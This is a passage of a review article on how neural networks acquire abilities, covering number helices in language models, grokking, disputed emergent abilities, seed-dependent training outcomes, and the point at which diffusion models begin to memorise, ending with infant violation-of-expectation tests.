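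Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, or corkscrew. The circle with T = 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so it tracks the last digit, while the circle with T = 2 separates odd from even. For 37 + 25, the T = 10 circle gives an answer ending in 2 and the T = 2 circle gives an even answer. The sum, 62, fits both.

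To test whether the models use this helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced part of its activity with the activity for the original number, and measured how far the score of the original answer rose. The real activity raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer. A fitted helix raised it by 7.21, but a polynomial curve with a similar number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

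GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b, in roughly three stages. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for a and b to the position of the equals sign. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. This closely resembles the Clock method proposed for modular addition, except that a helix represents a number's size as well as its position on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is also the step still in dispute for the small networks. They also accept that the models, especially Llama, may use other methods alongside the Clock.

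Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had described the same kind of model differently. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, did most of the arithmetic in the middle and later layers of the smaller Llama. Most of these neurons followed narrow rules of thumb. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range, and neurons following other rules raised the score of the right answer, 158. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", and consider it neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation of sums.

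They sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into such types. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that type applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Several types support each answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero. Switching off the neurons that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number chosen at random.

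The two accounts probably conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to even numbers counts as a heuristic in one account and as part of the T = 2 circle in the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for individual neurons preserved roughly 75 per cent of the real neurons' performance, and rules that are not periodic may account for some of the rest. Both studies found parts of the models that are used for many different sums, so the models have learned structure, though it is less exact than the circuit in a small network that adds perfectly.

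Nikankin and colleagues also looked at how the heuristics developed in Pythia-6.9B. At checkpoints from step 23,000 to step 143,000, they found more and more of the final heuristic neurons and no sign of an earlier method that these replaced. They describe the mechanism as "emerging steadily rather than appearing abruptly". But step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so they did not see how the ability first appeared and would have missed a jump before that point.

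### Gradual learning from text, grokking from a table

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked how language models represent numbers during pretraining. Many researchers identify these representations by looking for waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the way a model encodes numbers. Fu and colleagues found these waves in every language model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers. The waves alone are therefore not evidence that a model has learned any arithmetic.

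A stricter test is whether a probe can recover a number's last digit from the model's representation of it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, stayed near 0 after training on the same text, although its waves were stronger. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the transformer's score fell to chance. It must have learned the digits from the contexts in which numbers appear.

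This criticism weakens any claim based only on a picture of the waves. It does not overturn the findings of Nanda and colleagues or of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who also intervened in their models and measured the effect on the answers.

During pretraining on ordinary text, both the waves and the probe's score rose smoothly. Fu and colleagues then trained transformers of the same size from scratch only on addition, with roughly 1,000 passes through about 500,000 sums with answers up to 999. With the AdamW optimiser, one run grokked, but another with a different random seed never generalised.

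Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, and they are not exactly comparable, because one experiment tracked how a model represents numbers and the other tracked whether it adds correctly. Still, a 300-million-parameter model can evidently grok when it repeats a small table many times, which supports the view that repetition matters more than model size.

### Proposals to cause grokking at scale

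Some writers hope to induce delayed generalisation deliberately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training far longer on the same data might produce "qualitative shifts from memorization to understanding", which would help as developers run short of high-quality text. The paper extrapolates from small algorithmic tasks.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2024) makes the more radical proposal of training oversized networks, with trillions of parameters, on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. The learning rate would be very high and would rise and fall in cycles. In theory, the large steps would move the network past solutions that merely fit the data and into one that generalises as people do. Gwern expects such a network to perform poorly until near the end of training and to memorise little. It would therefore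 skip the early fit to the training data that defines grokking, although Gwern uses that term.

The essay, last revised in June 2026, is speculative, and Gwern rates its central idea "unlikely" to be right. Song and Ye's experiments give the idea mixed support, because larger networks learned division in fewer passes but also memorised faster. Gwern suggests trying the method on arithmetic and small images, with deliberately difficult test cases.

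## Abilities that jump as language models grow

Claims about emergent abilities rest on comparisons between finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of examples of such abilities. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

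A model's failure at a task also did not reliably predict that larger models would fail. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

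### How scoring can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went further, arguing that the reported jumps probably come from the scoring rather than from any sudden change in the models.

Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability pᴸ. For a ten-token answer, a probability of 0.8 per token gives a fully correct answer about 11 per cent of the time, 0.9 gives 35 per cent and 0.99 gives 90 per cent. Raising accuracy per token by about a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.99, therefore raises the score about eightfold. At 0.5 per token, the whole answer is right about once in a thousand attempts, so the model would probably score zero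 on a test of 100 questions.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold, even though the answers are short. On a question with two options, a model's mark goes from zero to full when the probability it gives the right answer rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved steadily with size. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smaller models got some answers completely right. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200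 language tests, appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice.

In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite a finding by Ganguli and colleagues that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If the answers have three digits and errors are independent, these scores correspond to getting each digit right about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the time. Per-digit accuracy then rose by roughly 19 percentage points per doubling of model size over the first interval and 13 over the second, so the improvement did not speed up, although three points are too few to establish a trend.

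Berti and colleagues are not convinced that scoring explains every jump. Partial credit may reward answers that only look similar to the right one. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Berti and colleagues also point to tests where the jump remains under a continuous measure. Du and colleagues, for example, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found jumps on two sets of exam questions when they used the Brier score.

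Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two collections of public models, one with 1,186 and the other with 4,569. Performance did not jump sharply with model size on any of twelve benchmarks. But these models came from many developers and differed in their training data. If each family of models jumped at a different size, the combined curve would still be smooth.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. Their argument is strong against jumps in exact-match scores, but it cannot rule out a sudden change that also appears in the probability of each token.

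### Two clusters of outcomes at one size

Training a large model is expensive, so charts of emergent abilities usually show only one run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked how much these charts depend on chance in that one run.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer from the last digit to the first and had markers to help them match up the digits. The researchers varied the number of layers and the width of each layer, and trained 200 models with different random seeds at every size.

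At many sizes, models trained on the same task with the same settings fell into two clusters, one that added the longer numbers well and one that almost always failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of runs that got more than 20 per cent of the sums right mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs.

A gradual change in the odds of success can look like a jump. Suppose a training run scores either 0 or 90 per cent, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average over many runs climbs evenly from 9 to 81 per cent, but a developer who trains one model at each size sees only scores of 0 or 90 per cent. In 57 per cent of such series, the score jumps once and stays high, at a size that depends partly on luck. In another 41 per cent, the ability appears at one size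 and is missing at a larger one.

The clusters might have been a product of exact-match scoring, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure. For each sum, they took the loss on the worst-predicted token, then averaged it over all the sums. They used the worst token because a single wrong digit makes a long answer wrong but hardly affects the average loss across its tokens. The results still formed two clusters, even though this measure cannot change faster than the loss on an individual token and so does not exaggerate small differences as exact match does.

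Models needed a minimum size to succeed. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs at that size still failed. A chart based on one run per size would therefore probably put the threshold too high.

The successful models had learned something about addition that applies beyond their training range, since they could not have memorised sums longer than any they had seen. The models that failed had also learned something. In a related counting task, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed on longer sequences.

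Another experiment shows that the two clusters can correspond to different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule produces a question that begins with "Does", while the other produces one that begins with "Doesn't". In one set of 80 runs with six-layer models, most models followed the correct rule every time on such sentences, but some never did.

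### Resetting part of a larger model

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They report 80 reinitialisations for each mix of data, though an appendix gives 20 for the mixes they tried with the larger model.

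Guessing among the four options on MMLU gives 25 per cent. For the version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, the results depended on the share of exam questions in the training data:

| Share of MMLU questions | Results across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Most models score close to 0 |
| 10 per cent | One cluster scores close to 0, the other 25 per cent or more |
| More than 20 per cent | All models score around 25 per cent or more |

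With 10 per cent exam questions in the training data, the version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25 per cent or more. The loss on the exam questions also formed clusters in the smaller model, and a statistical test showed that these were very unlikely to be random variation within a single group. The loss on the general training data formed one smooth group, so the clusters did not simply reflect some seeds producing better models overall.

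A score near zero is far below what guessing would achieve, because the model failed to produce valid answers such as "B". Most of the jump therefore comes from learning the format of the test, and a model that scores 25 per cent may be guessing, without any knowledge of the subjects.

Resetting one attention layer and the output layer also only approximates a fresh run. The other layers keep what they learned in the original pretraining, and every seed starts with the same copy of them. Separately pretrained models would differ in every layer, which could make their results more or less varied. The experiment shows that two clusters can occur in a real language model, but not how often a large developer would get a different result by repeating its whole training run.

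### When the ability appears

The random seed also affects when an ability appears during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. These models were pretrained from scratch, so no layers had to be reset.

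In one of the four simple tasks, the model read a string, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. In the others, it had to repeat a phrase from earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

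All 20 models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned the copying task. Some smaller models had not learned it when training ended at step 143,000. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times.

The scoring cannot explain these jumps, because the probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. For most of training, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. A change within that interval takes less than 1 per cent of training, though it may look gradual from one step to the next.

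A chart of ability against model size depends partly on when training stops. Berti and colleagues report that the larger models Du and colleagues trained improved abruptly on several exam and mathematics tests once their pretraining loss fell below a certain value. That value did not depend on the model's size. However, Elhady and colleagues found two models with the same loss but very different abilities, so the pattern is not universal.

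These results support part of the idea that large models seem to gain abilities suddenly because they learn them sooner than small models do. They do not show that every small model would eventually learn the same abilities, since some may lack the capacity.

### Moving attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues also tested what had changed inside the models. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is then a weighted sum:

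output = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the information the head can take from the first token, and s₁ is the weight it gives to that token. The weights for all the positions in a text make up the attention pattern, which determines where the head takes information from. The v terms determine what that information is.

For each ability, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had it with the one just before. They ran both on the same text and copied the later attention pattern into the earlier model, one head at a time. Everything else in the earlier model stayed the same, including the v terms and the neurons. They then picked the 16 heads whose new patterns most raised the probability of the right token, and replaced all 16 patterns together. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints.

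The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed to use the information, but lacked a way to bring it from the right places. New attention patterns alone would have helped much less if the neurons had also needed to change a great deal.

In the copying task, two of the heads had easily recognisable patterns. One attended to the previous token, so each position could carry information about the token before it. The other attended to the token the model had to copy. Suppose the text is "A B C D A B C". The first head can mark D as the token that follows C, and the second can use that mark to find D and copy it to the end. Neither head is much use without the other, which may be one reason the ability appears so abruptly.

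The evidence has limits. Baherwani and colleagues used one example for each task in their main analysis and chose the heads by their effect on that same example, so some improvement was to be expected. A model may also learn to handle different examples at different times, which would make its average score rise more gradually. When the researchers compared several copying examples in the 410-million-parameter models, any two shared about 6 of their 16 most important heads. That is far more than chance would produce, but the models do not rely on exactly the same heads every time. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are much simpler than most on Wei and colleagues' list.

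An artificial task supports the same explanation. Small transformers had to predict rows of coloured cells in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With longer rows, the models went longer without making progress, although the rule was no more complicated. With rows of 512 cells, they learned nothing in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the three relevant cells, the models began to learn almost immediately.

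Adding attention heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads has a better chance of finding one. This could help explain why larger models acquire these abilities earlier and more reliably.

### A smooth loss made of many jumps

The average pretraining loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, even when particular abilities jump. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a way to reconcile these patterns in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first.

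Suppose the quantum in position k is useful on a share of the training text proportional to

k^−(α+1)

where α sets how quickly the shares fall. If α is 0.4, the tenth quantum is useful about 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often. A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs one of the rest. Adding up their shares gives

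L(n) ≈ L∞ + c · n^−α

Here L(n) is the loss, L∞ is the loss that would remain if the model learned every quantum, and c is a constant. Each new quantum removes a small amount of loss all at once, but there are so many quanta that the fall in total loss looks smooth. If the number of quanta a model can learn is proportional to its number of parameters, the loss also falls smoothly with size.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks to fit these assumptions. Each subtask required the network to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones, and some subtasks were much more common than others. As the researchers increased the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training, the networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

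In this model, an ability jumps if it depends on a single quantum and improves gradually if it depends on many quanta spread along the sequence. The average loss alone cannot distinguish a language model that learns everything gradually from one that learns in thousands of small jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found such jumps by dividing the loss curve into parts, for instance one for each group of training data. Many of these parts changed abruptly at different times, and the changes disappeared when all the data was averaged together.

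The quantization model fits real language less neatly than it fits the artificial subtasks. When Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens, the loss on some tokens fell suddenly at one size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens requires many quanta. They also admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation and that, without repeated runs, some of the sudden improvements could be noise.

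Other researchers have found further problems with the quantisation model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how loss falls with more parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with more training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model treats skills as independent, although one may depend on another, and that the quanta researchers find often match no recognisable skill. The model shows convincingly that sudden learning and a smooth loss are compatible, but it is weaker evidence that language models learn everything in separate pieces.

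### Why these jumps are not grokking

The Pythia experiments have no equivalent of grokking's memorising stage. The models trained on about 300 billion tokens, far more text than even the largest could store, so they cannot have memorised the corpus before learning to copy.

Baherwani and colleagues also distinguish their jumps from grokking, because in their experiments the training loss itself drops suddenly. Zhao and colleagues found a gap between training and test performance in their addition experiments, but the test sums were longer than any in training. They also compared models at the end of training, which does not show that the unsuccessful ones would have improved with more training.

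Both kinds of jump followed earlier learning that had not yet shown in the models' output. In modular addition, most of the circuit was in place before accuracy rose, and in the Pythia models, most of what the task required was in place before the attention patterns formed.

### A jump between product generations

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test recently made a very large jump. The test places an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment but frontier models scored under 1 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup in November.

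This apparent emergent ability is not evidence that size produced the jump, because the models tested in March and November were different products. Between product generations, developers change the training data and methods, and often the amount of computing a model uses to work out each answer. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a comment on the previous version, Marcus (2026) complained that outsiders knew little about how the system works. They therefore cannot tell which of these changes mattered.

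A model's score also depends on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the standard setup, which lets a model keep notes as it goes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The same model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own setup, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The score was 37 percentage points higher without any change in the model's size or training.

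To isolate the effect of size, OpenAI would have to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same method, test them with the same setup, and repeat the training at each size with different seeds. Nobody has published such a series for ARC-AGI-3.

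## Image generators that generalise first and memorise later

A network that has memorised half of an arithmetic table can still learn to fill in the other half, because a stored answer and a calculated one are equally correct. But an image generator that memorises its training set perfectly can produce only copies. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) therefore call memorisation and generalisation incompatible in diffusion models. In most experiments, these models generalise first and start copying later, the reverse of grokking.

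### Training a diffusion model and drawing with it

At each training step, a program adds random noise to a training image and gives the result to the network, which predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image, so the network is in effect a denoiser. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time. Text-to-image models also receive a description of the picture.

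Many clean images could lie behind one noisy image. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. If the only candidates are the n training images x₁ to xₙ, that guess is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here y is the noisy image, σ is the strength of the noise and ‖y − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the noisy image and training image i.

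Suppose the training set consists of two one-pixel images with brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and the noisy pixel has brightness 0.4. With strong noise (σ = 1), the weights are nearly equal and the best guess is 0.49. With weak noise (σ = 0.1), the first image gets 99.8 per cent of the weight and the guess is 0.20. As the program removes noise, it settles on one of the two training images and almost never on a brightness in between.

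A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce the photographs it was trained on. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) cites Bertrand and colleagues' conclusion that such models generalise precisely when they fail to reach this perfect minimum.

### When copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long that failure lasts. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces and generated 10,000 images at each of many points in training. They judged quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from its second-nearest, because a new face is usually about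 equally far from both.

In a network with 4 million parameters, the images reached their best quality at about step 100,000, however many faces were in the training set. The network began copying training images after about 300 steps per image in the set, which is step 300,000 for 1,000 images and step 3 million for 10,000. The larger set therefore extends the period in which the network draws good new faces from about 200,000 steps to 2.9 million.

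Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to their size even when each network trained on its whole set at every step. After a given number of steps, every network had seen each of its images equally often, so the delay did not arise simply because a network with more images sees each one less often.

Doubling the width of the network roughly halved both the time it took to generalise and the time it took to memorise, so it still generalised first. By contrast, adding parameters to the transformers that Song and Ye trained on division sped up memorising much more than generalising.

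These networks had at most 16 million parameters, but *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that larger image generators, including Stable Diffusion, also generalise before they memorise, as do diffusion models that generate text.

### Why individual images take longer to learn

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. Its first layer is random and frozen, and only the second layer learns. Training such a network amounts to learning many separate patterns, each at its own speed. After training time τ, the remaining error in a pattern is proportional to

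e^(−λτ)

where λ is the speed for that pattern. If one pattern has λ = 1 and another has λ = 0.01, then at τ = 3 the network has learned 95 per cent of the first and 3 per cent of the second. The second pattern needs until τ = 300 to get as far.

When the network has far more parameters than training images, the speeds at which it learns different patterns form two widely separated groups. The fast patterns describe the distribution the images come from, and their speeds do not depend on the number of images. The slow patterns describe chance features of the particular training set, and the time needed to learn them grows in proportion to the number of images.

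The ideal solution for a finite training set also has sharp detail around every training image, but neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones. A smooth fit is close to the true distribution, so the network generalises before it starts copying training images. If there are too many images for its capacity, it never reaches the copying stage.

The analysis assumes that the data follow a bell curve and the features stay fixed. It explains why there are two timescales, but not how a network learns what a face looks like.

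### What decides the order

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, varied the difficulty of the rule while keeping the rest of the task the same. Each picture had 36 black or white pixels, divided into equal groups, and every group had to contain an even number of black pixels. Larger groups make the rule harder. The researchers dated rule learning to the step when 90 per cent of generated pictures obeyed the rule, and memorisation to the step when 10 per cent were copies.

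With 4,096 training pictures, rule learning took about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Copying started at roughly the same time whatever the rule. The fitted formula was

T_mem ≈ 35 · N^1.14

where N is the number of training pictures. For 4,096 pictures, this gives about 460,000 steps. With groups of six, the model memorised before it could learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 pictures, but it learned the rule from 4,096. It did not learn any rule with groups of nine or more within a million steps.

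The order therefore depends on whether the network generalises or memorises faster. A network can quickly learn roughly how faces are distributed, but it takes a long time to memorise thousands of them. An arithmetic table has few entries to memorise and a rule that is slow to find, so memorising often comes first.

But memorising first is not enough to produce grokking. When Wang and colleagues gave their generators rules that were too hard, the generators memorised the training data and did not later generalise. They trained without weight decay, which may have mattered, but a more basic difference is that copying gives a generator a lower training loss than the true distribution does. Further training therefore moves it towards memorisation. An arithmetic network can move away from memorisation with further training, because the rule for modular addition gives the right answer for every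 training example and switching to it need not raise the training loss.

The new pictures that obeyed the rule were mostly new arrangements of groups from the training set. This is combinatorial generalisation, and a model could achieve it by storing the valid groups. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that the model produced new valid groups. However, the 4,096 training pictures already contained nearly every valid group of up to 12 pixels, so there were few new ones it could have produced at those sizes.

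### Two networks trained on different faces

With photographs, there is no list of valid images to check against. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) instead trained two networks on separate sets of faces, started both from the same noise and compared the results.

When the two networks were trained on separate sets of up to 100 faces each, they reproduced faces from their own sets. With 1,000 faces per set, their outputs still resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any in either set.

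If each network had been reproducing its own training images, the two would have drawn different people. The matching face must come from what the training sets have in common or from the design the networks share. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than a low average loss on test images, which does not show that a model's output is independent of its particular training examples. Near-duplicates in both sets could have made two memorising networks agree, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed duplicates first.

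*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) follows the same comparison through training. Two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces at first generated increasingly similar images. Once the models began memorising, their images became less alike and closer to each model's own training set.

Distance from the training images is a weaker test, because an image can be new without the model having learned the distribution. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, also compared generated images with each other and found some that matched no training image but appeared repeatedly. These "spurious" images were most common at training-set sizes between those that produced copying and those that produced generalisation.

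Agreement does not show that the networks have learned the right structure. Two models trained on separate sets of daytime street photographs might agree perfectly and both be unable to draw a street at night. Two networks may also make the same mistakes because they share a design.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a shared mistake of this kind. They trained a network on pictures of discs that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, size, and the brightness of the disc and background. With weak noise, an ideal denoiser would keep only those five kinds of variation. The network also kept wave-like patterns along the edge of the disc and across the background, so it left in some of the noise.

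Networks trained on faces use similar waves that follow the contours of the image. When the researchers shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, which preserves all the information but destroys the contours, the network did much worse. The networks seem to have learned a general structure of smooth regions and edges, which suits photographs well but does not describe a disc exactly.

### New combinations of familiar features

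A generator may also have to combine features that it has never seen together. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data included four of the eight combinations, and the models learned those first. They learned to generate combinations that differed from a training combination in one feature at around epoch 20, and suddenly learned to generate a small blue triangle, which differed in two, at around epoch 40.

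Okawa and colleagues attribute the jump to multiplication, much as Schaeffer and colleagues did for exact-match scores, because the picture is right only if its shape, size and colour all are. They also give a formula for the case in which the model has a probability p of learning each feature at every step:

P(t) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)ⁿ

This is the probability that the model has learned all n features after t steps. With p = 0.1 and n = 3, the model has learned a given feature by step 5 with probability 0.41, but all three with probability only 0.07. By step 20, these probabilities are 0.88 and 0.68.

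The jump is harder to dismiss as a product of scoring here, because a small red triangle does not match the prompt. In the actual model, the features also did not improve together. Colour improved last, which delayed the correct combination.

Okawa and colleagues write that the model first "memorizes" its training data, and they compare the delay to grokking. But they did not test whether the model copied training images. The model had learned to draw the training combinations, and the test combinations were outside the training data, so this delay is not the one that defines grokking.

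Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained similar models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue one. At first the models drew something close to one of the training combinations (case-based generalisation). Then the learning path turned sharply towards the right answer. Some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, but others never did.

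After about 6,000 steps, all five could combine the features if the researchers strengthened the signal for "blue" inside the network or exaggerated the colour in the prompt. Neither method worked before that point, so they were probably drawing on an ability the network already had rather than supplying it. An ordinary prompt did not yet make the network combine the features.

A model trained on celebrity photographs with no women in hats failed to generate a woman in a hat from an ordinary prompt, even after 2 million steps. But the internal intervention started to work at around step 500,000.

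Park and colleagues distinguish this from grokking, partly because the ability appeared suddenly even inside the network. In modular addition, the internal circuit grew gradually before accuracy jumped.

### Tests from 2026

A test with two features and two values for each is easy. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used a harder one in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, with ten values for each feature and up to ten objects in a scene. The more combinations they left out of training, the worse the models did on those combinations. The models did best on new pairs of colours and worst on new pairings of colour and relative position.

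When the task was only to draw the right number of spheres, accuracy was nearly perfect with 2,000 training images, fell sharply with 10,000 and 50,000, and recovered with 100,000. The models could memorise the smallest set. At the intermediate sizes, they could no longer memorise the images but had not yet learned to count. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 captioned images for each task. Its accuracy on spatial relations rose, but its counting got worse even as the training loss fell.

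Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that the variety of training images matters more than their number. They trained models on four shapes and eight colours, using about 15,000 images each time. Models that saw a quarter of the shape and colour combinations drew 38 per cent of the missing ones correctly, with large differences between seeds. Those that saw half got 90 per cent right, and those that saw three quarters got 100 per cent.

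The models did much worse outside the training range. After training on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, every run could draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels, but none could draw one with a radius of 27. The models had learned something about size beyond copying the nearest training example, but it stopped working just past the edge of the data. Training on eight times as many images did not improve extrapolation in size, and neither did using a model with 306 million parameters instead of 22 million.

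Luck mattered more for rotation. Ten models trained on arrows at angles from 45 to 315 degrees were equally good within that range. Outside it, four were accurate at almost every angle, while three failed badly near zero degrees.

Sethi and colleagues also tested eight public text-to-image models. The best, FLUX.2 klein, put a circle in the requested part of the picture 89 per cent of the time and drew the right number of circles 58 per cent of the time. None followed a requested size better than chance. When the requested width increased by 100 pixels, the circle grew by only 1 to 8 pixels on average.

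The problem may lie partly in giving these models their instructions as text. When the researchers replaced the numerical input of their own small model with encoded sentences, the model still drew every training size correctly, but its accuracy on the sizes in between fell from 97 to 13 per cent.

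## A video model that is surprised by impossible events

Infants cannot follow instructions or describe what they expect, so developmental psychologists test their knowledge of physics by measuring how long they look at things. AI researchers have adapted this method to test what video models predict will happen next, without asking them questions or having them draw anything.

### Surprise as a test

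In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant sees two nearly identical scenes, one of which contains an impossible event. In one such test, the impossible event is an object that passes behind a screen and comes out from behind a second screen without crossing the gap between them. Infants of two and a half months look longer at this than at an object that crosses the gap, which suggests that they expected a continuous path. They might also look longer because they prefer one picture, so experimenters usually get them used to similar scenes first.

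These experiments are important evidence for the core-knowledge hypothesis, which holds that humans have innate or early-developing systems for reasoning about basic matters such as objects, space and number. Similar findings in apes, crows, dolphins and chicks suggest that such systems evolved long ago. Some engineers concluded that a machine would also need a built-in representation of objects, and Wu, Smith and their colleagues built physics-engine systems this way.

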